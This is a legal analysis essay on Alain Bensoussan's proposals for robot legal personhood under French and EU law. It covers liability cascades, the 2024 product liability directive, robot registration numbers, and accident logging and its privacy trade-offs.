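# Alain Bensoussan on liability, registration and insurance for autonomous robots

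## Why does Bensoussan think existing liability law fails for autonomous robots?

Alain Bensoussan is a Paris lawyer and was one of the first in France to specialise in computer law. His firm, Alain Bensoussan Avocats Lexing, opened a robot law department in 2012. He also founded and chairs the Association du droit des robots, which campaigns for rules specific to robots. He has written several books on robot law with his son Jérémy Bensoussan, including *Droit des robots* in 2015, a comparative handbook in 2016 and another book in 2019.

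Bensoussan proposes a new legal status for intelligent robots, the robot person (*personne robot*). It would be a category between people and things, modelled on the legal personality of companies, and would come with rules for identifying robots, tracking them and compensating the people they harm.

Much of his argument for that status rests on liability. He thinks existing law gives no reliable way to identify who must pay when an autonomous robot hurts someone. An example from the law lecturer Nevejans (2017), in *Comment protéger l'homme face aux robots ?*, makes this claim easier to judge: a robot lawnmower strays out of its working area and injures a child.

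### The rules a victim can already use

French law gives the child's family several possible claims. Bensoussan's texts cite Civil Code articles by their old numbers, which an ordinance of 10 February 2016 changed.

| Regime | What the victim must show | Article Bensoussan cites | Article today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | A person's fault, damage, and a causal link | 1382 | 1240 |
| Custody liability | Damage caused by a thing in someone's custody | 1384 | 1242, first paragraph |
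| Product liability | Damage, a defect in the product, and a causal link | 1386-1 and following | 1245 to 1245-17 |
| Employer's liability | Damage caused by an employee in the course of the job | 1384 | 1242 |

Fault is the hardest route. The family would have to find somebody who did something wrong in designing, programming or using the mower.

Custody liability (*responsabilité du fait des choses*) requires much less of them. It applies when there is a thing, the thing caused the damage, and someone had custody of it. The custodian (*gardien*) is whoever has the use, direction and control of the thing. That definition comes from the Franck ruling of 2 December 1941, a stolen-car case decided by the joint chambers of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. The owner had lost all three to the thief, so he was no longer liable for the harm the car did.

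*L'élévation des robots à la vie juridique*, a doctoral thesis from Toulouse (Guegan, 2016), has a chapter on how this works for robots. Courts presume that the owner is the custodian. If a moving thing touches the victim, they also presume that it caused the damage, so the child's family would need to prove little more than the collision. The owner cannot escape liability by showing that he was careful. Nevejans notes that only *force majeure* or the victim's own fault will help him.

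A product liability claim is made against the producer and, again, requires no proof of fault. A product is defective when it does not offer the safety that people can legitimately expect. French courts insist that a dangerous product is not necessarily defective. Nevejans gives the example of an assistance robot that cannot detect a child's hand under its wheels. The producer would have to warn buyers explicitly, and a robot sold without the warning would not offer the safety they expect. Even then, the producer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the robot went on sale.

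Bensoussan rejects employer's liability as a basis under current law, although a robot does a job for somebody. An employer answers for a subordinate, but the law does not recognise a relationship of subordination between a user and a machine, and a machine is not a person. If a human employee causes harm while using a robot, the employer may still be liable for the employee, but not for the robot.

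### Who controls a machine that acts alone?

In a 2013 magazine column, Bensoussan argued that existing liability law is a poor fit for autonomous robots. As he described the law, the person who controls a machine is liable for it while it works properly. If it malfunctions, the manufacturer is liable, provided the user followed the instructions. He thought these rules were poorly suited to a machine that reacts to its surroundings by itself and copes with some unforeseen events. His example was a robot that misjudges what somebody needs and makes an unfortunate decision on its own. The cause might be the designer's architecture, a programmer's line of code, a manufacturing flaw, misuse by the user, or the robot itself. He saw a liability void where nobody can determine which of them is responsible.

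Some of this is a problem of evidence, because a liable person exists but the victim can't find out who it is. The deeper legal difficulty, which Guegan explains, is control. Suppose an android that can do its owner's shopping goes out unasked and knocks someone over, and the owner could not have stopped it. If custody means actual mastery of the thing, as it has since Franck, then he arguably lost custody when the android left, much as the owner of the stolen car did, but there is no thief to take his place as custodian.

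French lawyers once used a distinction that seems to fit this problem, between custody of a thing's structure (its internal make-up) and custody of its behaviour (how somebody uses it). The Cour de cassation drew on it in a 1956 case about exploding oxygen cylinders. A carrier who merely handles a sealed cylinder cannot control what happens inside it, so the manufacturer may remain responsible for an explosion. Applied to the mower, the distinction would make the manufacturer responsible for a steering failure and the owner responsible for a careless choice of lawn.

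The distinction between structure and behaviour would answer Bensoussan only in part. A learning robot's behaviour comes from its software, which changes with use, so a fault can lie partly in each. The distinction may no longer matter anyway. According to Nevejans, a European Court of Justice ruling of 25 April 2002 ended it, and the victim of an exploding gas cylinder can now treat the cylinder as a defective product.

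She prefers to broaden the idea of control. Someone who throws a stone remains its custodian while it is in the air, because he chose where to send it. A court could similarly hold that a person who gives an autonomous robot a task keeps custody while the robot carries it out. The mower's owner set it to cut the grass, so he would be liable for where it went, and Parliament would not need to amend the Code. She also considers copying the rule on animals in article 1243, which makes an owner liable even for an animal that has escaped, but that would require legislation. Her preferred argument is weaker for Guegan's android, which went out without being given a task.

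French judges' record suggests they might go that far. In 1984 the full court of the Cour de cassation held that a three-year-old boy was the custodian of the stick with which he had put out another child's eye. Guegan regards such rulings as a distortion of what custody means, since a toddler hardly directs or controls anything in the ordinary sense, and uses them to ask whether a robot could one day be its own custodian. The rulings also seem to show that French courts have been willing to find a custodian when the victim would otherwise have nobody to sue.

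By 2015 Bensoussan was claiming much less than a legal void. In *Droit des robots*, an interview of 30 July 2015 that shares its title with the book, he said that existing law could apparently handle most of the robots then in use, through product liability, custody liability and the safety obligations in contracts. His doubts were about more sophisticated machines. For instance, if a car crashes while its autonomous system is driving, it may be hard to identify who owes the compensation. This position is close to Guegan's conclusion that custody liability suits contemporary robots perfectly well but will be hard to apply to intelligent, autonomous ones.

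The government of the day was more willing to see a need for reform. In March 2015, the deputy Cresta asked in *Question écrite n° 75998* who would be liable for harm done by a robot. The government answered in November that the spread of robots required the law to evolve and that liability was central to the work ahead, but it proposed no rule.

### Defects in a machine that learns

Bensoussan's fullest treatment of liability is in a white paper on robot law, which he wrote with Renaud Champion, an investor in robotics companies. SYMOP, the French association of machinery makers, commissioned it. They interviewed 24 people, mostly between November 2015 and May 2016. Most were manufacturers, engineers and researchers, and only three were lawyers. One of the lawyers, Professor Alexandra Bensamoun, told them that custody liability would not be enough.

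Their liability chapter is more cautious than the 2013 column. They accept that a user can have custody of a robot, physically or through its programming, and is then liable for it. They criticize product liability more sharply, starting with its treatment of software. A robot is part hardware and part program, and in 2016 it was uncertain whether a program counted as a product. The best authority they could find was a 1998 ministerial answer, in which the minister accepted that software could be a product only where it directly endangered people or property, and thought such cases would be rare.

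They are more troubled by robots that learn. They write that the producer's strict liability becomes less suitable as a robot gains autonomy in its decisions, and that liability should pass to the user as the robot learns. Learning does create a legal difficulty, because under the 1985 European rules, which France adopted in 1998, a producer can escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the product left its hands. A mower that learned a dangerous behaviour in its third year might have been safe when it was sold. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an artificial intelligence researcher they interviewed, added that these machines are so complex that people cannot always anticipate how they will respond.

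Bensoussan gave his best illustration later, in the interview *IA : pour un droit de rupture* (Rozenfeld, 2021). He said that two autonomous cars from the same manufacturer will behave differently depending on whether they learned in London, Paris or Mexico City. He was commenting on a French ordinance of April 2021 that makes the manufacturer liable while the car drives itself. He approved of it as a stopgap but thought it arbitrary in the long run, because it holds the manufacturer liable for an accident whatever the car has since learned.

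The example shows that one model can turn into several different drivers, but it is much less clear that this supports moving liability to the user. The buyer in Mexico City did not design the traffic her car learned from. The manufacturer decided that the car would learn, what it would learn from, and within which limits. If the manufacturer also trained the car before the sale, the user had no part in the training.

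Nevejans objects to shifting the burden to users. She argues that they cannot technically prevent a robot's unpredictable behaviour, so making them pay for it protects nobody and leaves manufacturers indifferent to a risk that only they can reduce. She also thinks it impossible to calculate a share of liability from how long a user spent training the robot, as the European Parliament had suggested in a resolution of February 2017. In general, she thinks the supposed legal void is exaggerated. A mower that wanders off is behaving abnormally, but everyone can foresee that it might. In her view, a robot so unpredictable that nobody could foresee the danger would be defective for that very reason, and its producer should pay.

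This seems right for most accidents, though the treatment of proof is rather brief. Showing a court that a learning system was defective is expensive, and the manufacturer usually holds the evidence. It also matters who commissioned the white paper, because machinery makers have obvious reasons to like a rule that relieves the producer of liability as the product becomes more autonomous.

Bensoussan's own firm had meanwhile taken a more orthodox view when advising a client on the launch of a humanoid robot. According to Le Monde du Droit's *Alain Bensoussan Avocats : Robot* (2015), the firm concluded that product liability applied unless the client could effectively separate the software from the rest of the robot. It then built a sales strategy that presented the robot as experimental and was open about the risks.

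### What the 2024 directive changes

European law has since changed on most of these points. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of 23 October 2024 replaces the 1985 product liability rules. Kowalski (2026), the Paris Bar's rapporteur, examines it in detail in *Rapport sur le projet de transposition en droit français de la directive*.

Software now counts as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or as a later update. So do the connected digital services that a product needs to work. This settles the doubt left by the 1998 ministerial answer. The maker of a faulty software component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished robot, which gives the victim a second party to sue.

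The directive takes the opposite position to the white paper on learning. In *Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853*, the deputy Houlié pointed out in December 2025 that a court deciding whether a product is defective must take into account its capacity to learn or change after the sale. The directive also introduces the idea of the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control of a product if it supplies updates, is able to supply them, or allows others to modify the product, and it can then be liable for a defect that appears only after the sale. Kowalski gives the example of an autonomous car that crashes because of a bad remote update.

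The manufacturer therefore appears to be liable for the London and Mexico City cars for as long as it can update them. Anyone who substantially modifies a robot outside the manufacturer's control becomes liable in turn. This addresses a concern raised by one of the white paper's interviewees about consumers who reprogram their machines. It is less clear whether ordinary use that teaches a robot new behaviour could ever count as a substantial modification, and courts will probably have to decide.

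The rules on proof may matter most to victims. A judge can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence if the victim's claim has enough support, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The judge will presume a defect in any of these situations:

- the manufacturer does not produce the evidence;
- the product breaches mandatory safety requirements;
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

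If the victim establishes a defect and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the judge also presumes that the defect caused the damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim who shows that a defect or a causal link is likely can ask the judge to presume the defect, the link or both. The child's family could argue, without having to explain what the mower had learned, that a mower which leaves its lawn on an ordinary afternoon has obviously malfunctioned. The manufacturer would then have to show otherwise.

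However, the producer is still liable only if the product is defective. If the mower was as safe as anyone could expect and still hurt the child, the family must again rely on custody liability and face the argument about control. France also could not use the new regime to try out the white paper's idea. The directive fully harmonises the rules, so, with a few exceptions, member states may not make the producer's liability stricter or lighter than it provides.

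The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the summary in Parlement européen's *Responsabilité du fait des produits défectueux* (2024). Older robots stay under the old regime (Legal 500, *France Product Liability*). Since a victim can sue the producer for up to ten years after the product goes on the market, French courts could still be applying the 1985 rules to a mower sold in the autumn of 2026 in 2036 or later.

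France must write the directive into its Civil Code by the same date. The justice ministry sent a draft to the Paris Bar for comment on 27 January 2026. Kowalski found it broadly faithful to the directive, but noted that it did not explicitly deal with the maker of an integrated software component. It also left out medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of private data, both of which the directive covers.

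The draft's fate is less certain. In early December, actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l'avenir incertain* reported that Parliament had still not adopted an earlier general bill adapting French law to EU law, and that the government had just tabled another, with 52 articles on widely varying subjects. Neither bill is confirmed to carry the product liability rules, so France may not have a text by 9 December. A delay would matter because a directive does not by itself create obligations between a victim and a private manufacturer. Until France transposed the directive, judges would have to interpret the existing articles in line with it as far as possible.

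The Commission has withdrawn the other half of the European plan, a separate AI Liability Directive proposed in 2022. It would have helped victims who sue for fault by giving them access to evidence and a presumption of causation. *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026) records that the Commission announced its intention to withdraw the proposal in February 2025 and formally did so on 6 October 2025. A family that wants to sue the mower's owner for carelessness, or a company for using a robot it should have switched off, must still prove the fault and the causal link under article 1240, with no easier rules of proof for autonomous machines.

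## Who should answer for the harm, and in what order?

A person injured by a robot may be able to sue its user, its owner, its manufacturer or the developer of its software. Bensoussan proposed ranking them in a "cascade of responsibility" (*responsabilité en cascade*), in which they answer for the harm one after another. He changed the order repeatedly in 2014 and 2015, and from 2017 he wanted the robot itself to be liable.

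An invented accident makes the versions easier to compare. Anne rents a home robot from a leasing company. One firm built the robot, and another supplies the artificial intelligence (AI) platform that runs it. The robot learns from the people around it, and over several months Anne has taught it to hurry when she calls. One evening she calls, and the robot speeds down the hall and knocks over a visitor, who breaks her wrist.

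### Four rankings in two years

Bensoussan's *Charte des droits des robots* (2014) sets out ten short articles of robot law, which he described as still in the making. They apply to machines that make more than automatic decisions, move on their own and act in concert with people, so they would cover Anne's robot. Article 6 presumes that the user is liable and then ranks four kinds of people. Bensoussan changed the ranking in the charter dated 25 August (2015) and kept the new order in version 5.0 that September (2015). Earlier that year he had given two other orders, one in a magazine column and one in a July interview with the law journal *Recueil Dalloz*.

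| Date | Text | Order of liability | Who answers first to Anne's visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Charter, version 0.3 | User (presumed liable); funders of the robot's capital; owner; designer of the intelligent systems | Anne |
| Early 2015 | Magazine column | Designer of the AI; then the manufacturer, the owner or the user | The AI firm |
| 30 July 2015 | *Recueil Dalloz* interview | AI supplier; user; owner, if someone else. The manufacturer remains liable for safety defects | The AI firm |
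| 25 August and September 2015 | Charter, revised version and version 5.0 | User (presumed liable); maker of the AI platform; makers of the physical and software components; owner | Anne |

Bensoussan replaced the user with the AI's designer as the first party to answer for harm, then put the user first again less than four weeks after the *Recueil Dalloz* interview.

In the column, Bensoussan put the designer first because it had created the intelligence that the robot applies. He thought the user should generally rank above the owner, because interacting with the user can change how the robot behaves. A European robotics project had leaned towards the owner in a 2012 proposal, and he warned against stretching the idea of property that far. In July he again based the user's place on the robot's capacity to learn.

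Learning is a good reason to rank Anne above the leasing company, which has had nothing to do with the robot since delivery. It doesn't explain why, by the end of August, she also ranked above the AI firm. Perhaps the reason was practical, since the visitor knows who Anne is and may never have heard of the AI firm.

The funders are the oddest entry in the order of liability. The charter would give each robot its own capital, as a company has, and the 2014 version places the people who provided that capital second in line. Shareholders in an ordinary limited company risk only the money they put in. If a robot's funders also had to pay its victims from their personal funds, they would be worse off than shareholders, and few people would want to fund a robot. Bensoussan removed the funders from the order in 2015 but kept the robot's capital.

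The robot itself is not on the list, even though every version of the charter makes it a legal person with a name, a number, capital and a representative. Under article 6, only the people connected with the robot are liable to the victim.

### What moves a claim to the next person?

Under Article 6, Anne is presumed liable "unless proved otherwise", but Bensoussan did not specify what she would have to prove, which is the rule a cascade most needs. If she only has to show that she used the robot carefully, she will often escape liability, and the visitor will be worse off than under custody liability, where care is no defence. If she has to show that the AI platform caused the accident, she will need technical evidence that the AI firm probably holds.

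It is also unclear what happens if Anne is liable but has no money. The visitor might then turn to the AI firm, or be left with a judgment she cannot enforce. Bensoussan did not specify whether the visitor must pursue Anne first.

French law sets a cascade of liability for press offences. Article 42 of the law of 29 July 1881 makes the publisher liable first, then the author if there is no publisher to prosecute, then the printer, and finally the people who sell or distribute the text. The words "failing which" mark when the court moves to the next party. In his early 2015 column, Bensoussan called the AI designer's liability "principal" and everyone else's "subsidiary", which suggests a similar order, but he used neither word in the charter.

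The charter places robots under the ordinary law of human liability "in the following order". These two instructions conflict, because ordinary French law does not rank the people who are liable. When several people are responsible for the same damage, courts generally hold each of them liable to the victim for the whole sum, and the defendants then divide the cost among themselves.

One way to reconcile the two is to treat the order as a rule for that later division. The visitor could then sue anyone on the list, regardless of rank. If the order binds her too, she might have to bring up to four lawsuits in succession. Her claim against a maker might expire while she was still suing Anne, because product liability claims have a three-year time limit.

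### How the 2024 directive deals with several liable firms

European law now provides a much more precise list, though only for defective products. Article 8 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes these parties liable:

- the manufacturer, including a company that puts its own brand on a machine somebody else made;
- the maker of a defective component, including software, that went into the product under the manufacturer's control and made it defective;
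- if either maker is outside the EU, the importer and the maker's authorised representative, or, if there is neither, the company that handles storage, packing or dispatch;
- a distributor, if the victim cannot identify a liable firm in the EU and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked;
- some online marketplaces, on the same terms as distributors;
- anyone who substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially.

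Parts of the directive also form a cascade, but they state when liability passes to the next party. For example, the visitor can pursue the distributor if she asks it who built the robot and gets no answer within a month. The leasing company would probably count as a distributor, because it supplies the robot for use in the course of its business. It could avoid liability under the directive by naming the builder in time.

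The main defendants are not ranked. If the builder and the AI firm are both liable, the visitor can claim the full amount from either, and whichever pays can then seek a contribution from the other. Under Article 13, the builder also cannot reduce what it owes the visitor by showing that a third party contributed to the accident. The fact that Anne taught the robot to hurry would therefore not reduce the visitor's compensation. The visitor's own fault might reduce it, for instance if she had deliberately blocked the robot's path.

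Anne is not on the list, and teaching the robot would not put her there. Someone who modifies a product becomes liable as a manufacturer only if they then make it available on the market or put it into service, and the directive defines both as commercial activities. A private user who trains a robot at home does neither, and the same seems true of a consumer who reprograms a machine and keeps it. A leasing company that retrained its robots before renting them out could be liable as a manufacturer if the retraining changed the robots and their risks in ways the original manufacturer had not foreseen.

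The directive also addresses a complaint from within Bensoussan's own firm. Soulez (2018), in *Questions juridiques au sujet de l'intelligence artificielle*, wrote that a victim can easily pursue the builder, because hardware and software form a single complex product, but will find it harder to establish the liability of the company that publishes the AI platform. The builder rarely owns the platform, and Soulez noted that the companies were using contracts to settle who would bear the cost.

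Under the directive, the AI firm is directly liable as the maker of a defective component, and no contract can limit what a liable firm owes the victim. But a builder can agree by contract not to seek reimbursement from a software supplier, and the waiver is effective under the directive if the supplier was a small or very small company when it put the software on the market. The builder may then bear the whole loss even though the defect was in the software.

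If the robot was not defective, the visitor must fall back on custody liability and sue Anne or the leasing company.

For defective products, though, France could not now adopt Bensoussan's cascade if victims had to follow its order, because the directive does not let France change who is liable. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, one day earlier than planned before a correction published in May.

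### From a ranking of people to a liable robot

In 2017 Bensoussan proposed an "asymmetric two-phase" rule. The robot would in principle be liable to the victim, but a certified robot would only be presumed liable, except in cases of fraud.

If the robot were uncertified, the visitor would have to show little more than that it had injured her. If it were certified, its representative could try to rebut the presumption, though Bensoussan again left open what would count as a rebuttal and who would pay if it succeeded. The rule gives makers a reason to seek certification, but it also leaves the visitor better off if the robot that knocks her over is uncertified. This is strange, because she has no say in whether the robot is certified and her broken wrist is the same injury either way.

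Under the directive, by contrast, breaching safety rules counts against the maker, but complying with them is generally no defence, since a compliant product may still be less safe than people are entitled to expect. Compliance protects the maker only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect.

Soulez considered another order the following year. She used the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages within hours of its launch on Twitter, and asked whether its designer, user, owner or the chatbot itself should be responsible. She thought legal personality for intelligent systems would allow liability without fault and let the user bring a claim against the AI. Anne might then pay the visitor and recover the money from the robot.

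Bensoussan kept the cascade when he made the robot liable. In *Le droit naturel base de la personne robot ?* (Planète Robots, September 2018), he wrote that liability would "inevitably" be in cascade and would not necessarily fall on the designer. He repeated this almost word for word in *Il est temps de doter les robots d'une raison d'être* (2020), an interview in the same magazine, where he was publishing director. He gave no order either time. The two ideas are compatible if the robot pays the victim and the cascade determines who reimburses the robot, but he did not say so explicitly.

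By 2021 Bensoussan was proposing a simpler rule for victims. He told Rozenfeld that the robot should be liable without fault, much as a company is liable, and that its insurer should assess the victim's position and compensate her. He accepted a comparison with road accidents, especially those involving pedestrians. He did not mention the distinction between certified and uncertified robots. Anne's visitor would go straight to the robot's insurer, and nobody would need to ask what Anne had taught the robot. This version is the best for the visitor, but it leaves open whether the insurer could recover the money from Anne, the builder or the AI firm.

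### Does traffic law already recognise a robot person?

Bensoussan argues that French law has already moved toward his position. In *Relation Homme-Robot* (Piveteau, 2020), he pointed to the PACTE law of 2019, which protects drivers from criminal liability while an autonomous car being tested is driving itself. He called this an implicit recognition of robots' legal status and remarked that criminal law often anticipates civil law. He made the same claim to Rozenfeld about the April 2021 ordinance on delegated driving. He said the manufacturer answers for the car much as parents answer for their children, and he treated the rule as a way of compensating victims.

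The ordinance concerns criminal liability (*responsabilité pénale*), as its official title states in ecologie.gouv.fr's *Ordonnance n° 2021-443 du 14 avril 2021* (2021). According to the ministry's English summary, ecologie.gouv.fr's *Ordinance n° 2021-443* (2021), the manufacturer or its agent bears this liability while the automated system is active. Other provisions cover how the police find out whether the system was on, and how to contest a fine on the ground that it was. The ordinary rules on road accidents still determine who compensates an injured pedestrian.

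The comparison with parents is therefore misplaced. Civil law requires parents to pay for damage their children cause, but French criminal law punishes people only for their own acts. The claim of implicit recognition is also weak. Bensoussan argues that a driver can delegate only to something autonomous, and that whatever is autonomous should answer for what it does. But the ordinance moves liability from the driver to the manufacturer, who were both already legal persons, and does not make the car one.

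In the same interview, Bensoussan praised Nevada's law on autonomous cars as common sense because, as he described it, it makes whoever puts the car on the road responsible. This rule also works without treating the robot as a legal person.

### Would a liable robot let its maker off?

The European Parliament's resolution of February 2017 suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. In 2018 a group of researchers and lawyers objected in an open letter to the European Commission. Bensoussan quoted the letter in *Réflexions sur la personne robot* (Planète Robots, 2018). Some of the experts considered the idea "inappropriate and dangerous", and argued that a robot with a status modelled on that of humans would acquire human rights.

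That argument does little to weaken the case for a status modelled on companies, although Bensoussan acknowledged in 2020 that some opponents reject the company model too. In 2018 he also reported an objection that is more awkward for him, that the new status would let manufacturers escape their responsibilities. If the robot owes the money, the visitor may have no reason, or no right, to pursue the people who designed it.

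Bensoussan wrote that the status was in no way meant to exonerate manufacturers. He cited Mady Delvaux, the member of the European Parliament behind the resolution, for the view that it would simply clarify complex law so that victims could obtain compensation. But the status could still have the effect of exonerating manufacturers, and he proposed no rule that would keep the manufacturer liable alongside the robot.

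Two years later, when Piveteau put the objection to him, Bensoussan said that manufacturers are responsible "only" for the code, not for how the robot then arranges its decisions. He held the user responsible for the training. His example was a car whose owner must drive the same route fifty times before it can park there alone. If the owner skips the training and the car's records prove it, the owner is liable.

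Bensoussan's account runs into difficulty when everybody has followed the instructions. Suppose the AI firm's code contains no error and Anne trained her robot exactly as the manual required, but the robot still learned to rush down the hall without allowing for visitors. Neither the maker nor Anne seems to be responsible on his account. That leaves only the robot, so its insurer would pay for an accident that the maker might have prevented by limiting the robot's speed indoors. Under the directive, by contrast, the learned behaviour could make the robot defective.

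A more generous reading is possible. In the *Planète Robots* interview that autumn, Bensoussan had said that designers or the organisations using robots should write a robot's values and commitments into its source code and make them public. He called these the robot's *raison d'être*, after the statement of purpose that French companies may adopt, and told Piveteau that manufacturers answer for the *raison d'être*. If the code must include a commitment not to endanger people, a robot that can learn to run into them arguably has a fault in its code, which makes its maker liable. But on that reading, "only the code" covers most of what a robot could learn to do, leaving the robot much less to answer for.

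## How would robots be registered and their actions traced?

Whoever ends up paying compensation, the victim must first find out which robot hurt her, who is responsible for it and what it was doing at the time. Bensoussan proposed a register to answer the first two questions and compulsory records to answer the third.

### A number beginning with 3

A French social security number begins with 1 for a man and 2 for a woman. In a 2013 magazine column, Bensoussan suggested 3 for robots. The numbers would go into a file or online portal listing all the intelligent, autonomous robots that work in contact with the public.

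Bensoussan drew on civil status and the company register. He wanted to extend civil status (*état civil*), the official record of a person's identity, to robots so as to link each one to somebody responsible for it. A French company becomes a legal person when it registers, and he thought a file of robots would help a separate body of robot law to emerge.

A pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot that then drives off needs something like the company register, which anyone can use to find out who represents a company. French law restricts access to birth records and the use of social security numbers, so a system modelled on those would help a victim less. Bensoussan did not specify who could consult his file, but he told the magazine Emile & Ferdinand (2014) that the number was meant to identify robots and make claims possible against the robot, its maker, its supplier, its user or its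 owner.

The format of a social security number is also poorly suited to robots. After the first digit, it gives the year and month of birth, the department, the commune and a three-digit order number. Copied exactly, this format would let each commune register at most 999 new robots a month, which is too few for a large factory. Bensoussan may never have meant it so literally. By the end of 2015, he was writing in the journal of the gendarmerie that the number could "symbolically" begin with a 3 (Bensoussan (2015), *Data security and privacy en matière de robot*).

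### Which robots would need one?

In Les Inrocks' *Pourquoi les robots auront bientôt des droits* (2013), Bensoussan divided machines into three generations: simple automata such as coffee machines, automata with sensors, and robots that also have artificial intelligence. Only the third generation would get numbers, so the mower that injured the child would not have one, because he classed robot lawnmowers as automata with sensors. The article puts driverless cars in the same group, but a year later he cited them to Emile & Ferdinand as an example of robots that were already leaving the laboratory and needed new law. A register needs a firmer boundary, because a manufacturer has to know before the sale whether its machine belongs on it.

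Under article 2 of the charter, every robot has a name, an identification number, capital and a legal representative. In the 2015 versions, Bensoussan added that the representative could be a human being or a company. The charter's definition covers robots in private places as well as public ones, so Anne's home robot would have a number, although the 2013 file would probably have left it out.

The charter does not mention a register or say who issues the numbers. It also allows the representative to be someone other than the person liable. The leasing company would be the natural representative for a rented robot, but article 6 presumes that Anne, the user, is liable. A victim who looked up the robot might find only the leasing company, unless somebody updated the entry with every rental.

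In a 2017 column, Bensoussan called identification the first priority and wanted it to cover software robots as well as physical ones. This went beyond the charter, which applies only to machines that can move. In his 2018 column in Planète Robots, he suggested identifying a robot by a number or an IP address, the address a device uses on the internet. In 2020, he said that his first column on the subject, in January 2013, had already combined a name, a number and an IP address.

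An IP address alone would be a bad identifier for a robot. Internet providers can change a household's address, and the devices in a home usually share one, so the address would often lead to Anne's router rather than her robot. The robot would also have a new address as soon as she took it somewhere else.

### When is a copy another robot?

Bensoussan's 2018 argument for giving robots an identity starts from *ipséité*, the idea that each person is unique and distinct from every other. This idea is hard to apply to robots because the AI firm may run the same program on thousands of them, and an overnight update could change how they all behave. If the leasing company replaces Anne's robot and copies over what it had learned, the new robot may rush down the hall exactly as the old one did.

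The easiest solution is to give each robot's body a number. A victim could use it to find Anne or the leasing company, but not to find out which program was running or which other robots have the same fault. Numbering the programs is harder, because it isn't obvious whether a chatbot holding a thousand conversations at once is one software robot or a thousand, and Bensoussan did not say.

Bensoussan's company model offers a partial answer, though he did not develop it. A company keeps its registration number when it moves or changes directors, and files the change. A robot could likewise keep one number for life, with a new entry for each software version, transfer of learned data and change of responsible person. But a robot that learns and adapts every day changes too often for anyone to file every change.

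### What the charter would keep

Article 5 sets two retention periods, which Bensoussan left unchanged between 2014 and September 2015. Documentation of how the robot's hardware and software were made must stay available, in intelligible form, for the robot's working life and five years afterwards. The record of each operation must be kept for one month, so that people can reconstruct events after an accident. Article 7 also requires everyone in the cascade of responsibility to keep an inventory of the incidents they know of that could have serious human or economic consequences.

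Anne would therefore have to keep an inventory, which is a lot to ask of somebody renting a home robot. The AI firm's inventory would help her visitor much more, because it might show that robots in other homes had also learned to rush at people. But the charter gives victims no right to see it, and article 5 does not specify who holds the records.

The white paper recommended putting a black box in each robot, mainly so that liability could be divided proportionally among the user, the designer, the programmer and the integrator (the firm that assembles and installs the system). The box would also help people understand why the robot had made an unexpected decision.

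In the 2013 article in Les Inrocks, Christophe Leroux, a robotics researcher at France's atomic energy commission, had already described boxes that would record all of a robot's sensor signals. He mentioned legal personality for robots as "another solution", so he evidently did not think one required the other.

Sensor signals may show that Anne's robot was moving too fast. To find out why, an expert would also need the software version it was running that evening, since the robot might have responded more slowly to the same call two months earlier. Different companies may hold this evidence. 陈, 原 and 李 (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, point out that the manufacturer, the model company and the cloud platform each tend to know only part of how a robot works. If these companies' records of versions, permissions and events do not match, the lawyers write, a contract dividing their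 roles will not be enough to establish the facts.

### Is one month long enough?

Under Article 2226 of the Civil Code, the visitor has ten years from the date her injury stabilises to sue for bodily injury. A product liability claim has a three-year limit. Under the charter, however, the record of the accident could disappear after a month. She could ask a judge to order its preservation before any trial, but she would have to find a lawyer within days.

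The obvious fix is to preserve the record as soon as an accident happens. Article 5 doesn't provide for this, but it doesn't prevent the record from being kept longer.

Freezing a one-month record would not preserve the evidence of learning. Anne's lessons took several months, so the record would miss most of them. Bensoussan's self-parking car, if used once a week, would need records going back almost a year to show whether the owner had completed the fifty practice runs.

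The five-year period for keeping manufacturing documents is more sensible, since it matches the general time limit in article 2224 of the Code, but it is still too short for some injuries. If the leasing company scrapped the robot just after the accident, the builder could destroy its design records while the visitor still had years left to sue.

European law now requires a longer retention period than the charter's one month, at least for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The AI Act requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lives, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, subject to data protection law, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for businesses and public bodies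 that use the systems.

Six months is still far less than ten years, and the rules are not yet in force. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety legislation already regulates. The later date would more likely apply to a home robot, if its AI counted as high-risk at all.

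The retention period also limits how much the visitor can benefit from the 2024 directive's presumption against manufacturers that withhold evidence, because a manufacturer that deleted the log on schedule has nothing to withhold. But under the directive's recitals, a product without legally required logging equipment breaches safety rules, which is another ground for presuming a defect. A missing black box would therefore help her if the law required one.

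### Tracing the robot also traces Anne

In the 2017 column, Bensoussan wanted to record a robot's major and minor actions, as flight recorders do for aircraft, and called this the indispensable basis for any liability. He also identified the main objection, that whoever traces the robot's actions also traces the user's. He asked for a balance between traceability and anonymity but did not propose one.

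In the gendarmerie article, Bensoussan had already called service robots "concentrators of intimacy", because users tell them about their habits, their tastes in music and food, their allergies and their medical treatments. For Emile & Ferdinand, he gave the example of a robot that reminds a person with Alzheimer's disease of a grandson's birthday. He wanted to protect that intimacy by protecting the robot's memory.

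The precautions Bensoussan listed in 2015 include passwords, encryption and a duty of confidentiality for maintenance firms. These would keep strangers out but leave open what the manufacturer, an insurer or the visitor's lawyer may read. A log good enough to reconstruct the accident would also show when Anne was at home, what she asked for and who visited her. Article 3 of the charter places such data under data protection law, which forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. One month may have been his compromise between Anne's privacy and her visitor's claim, although he did not explain the figure.

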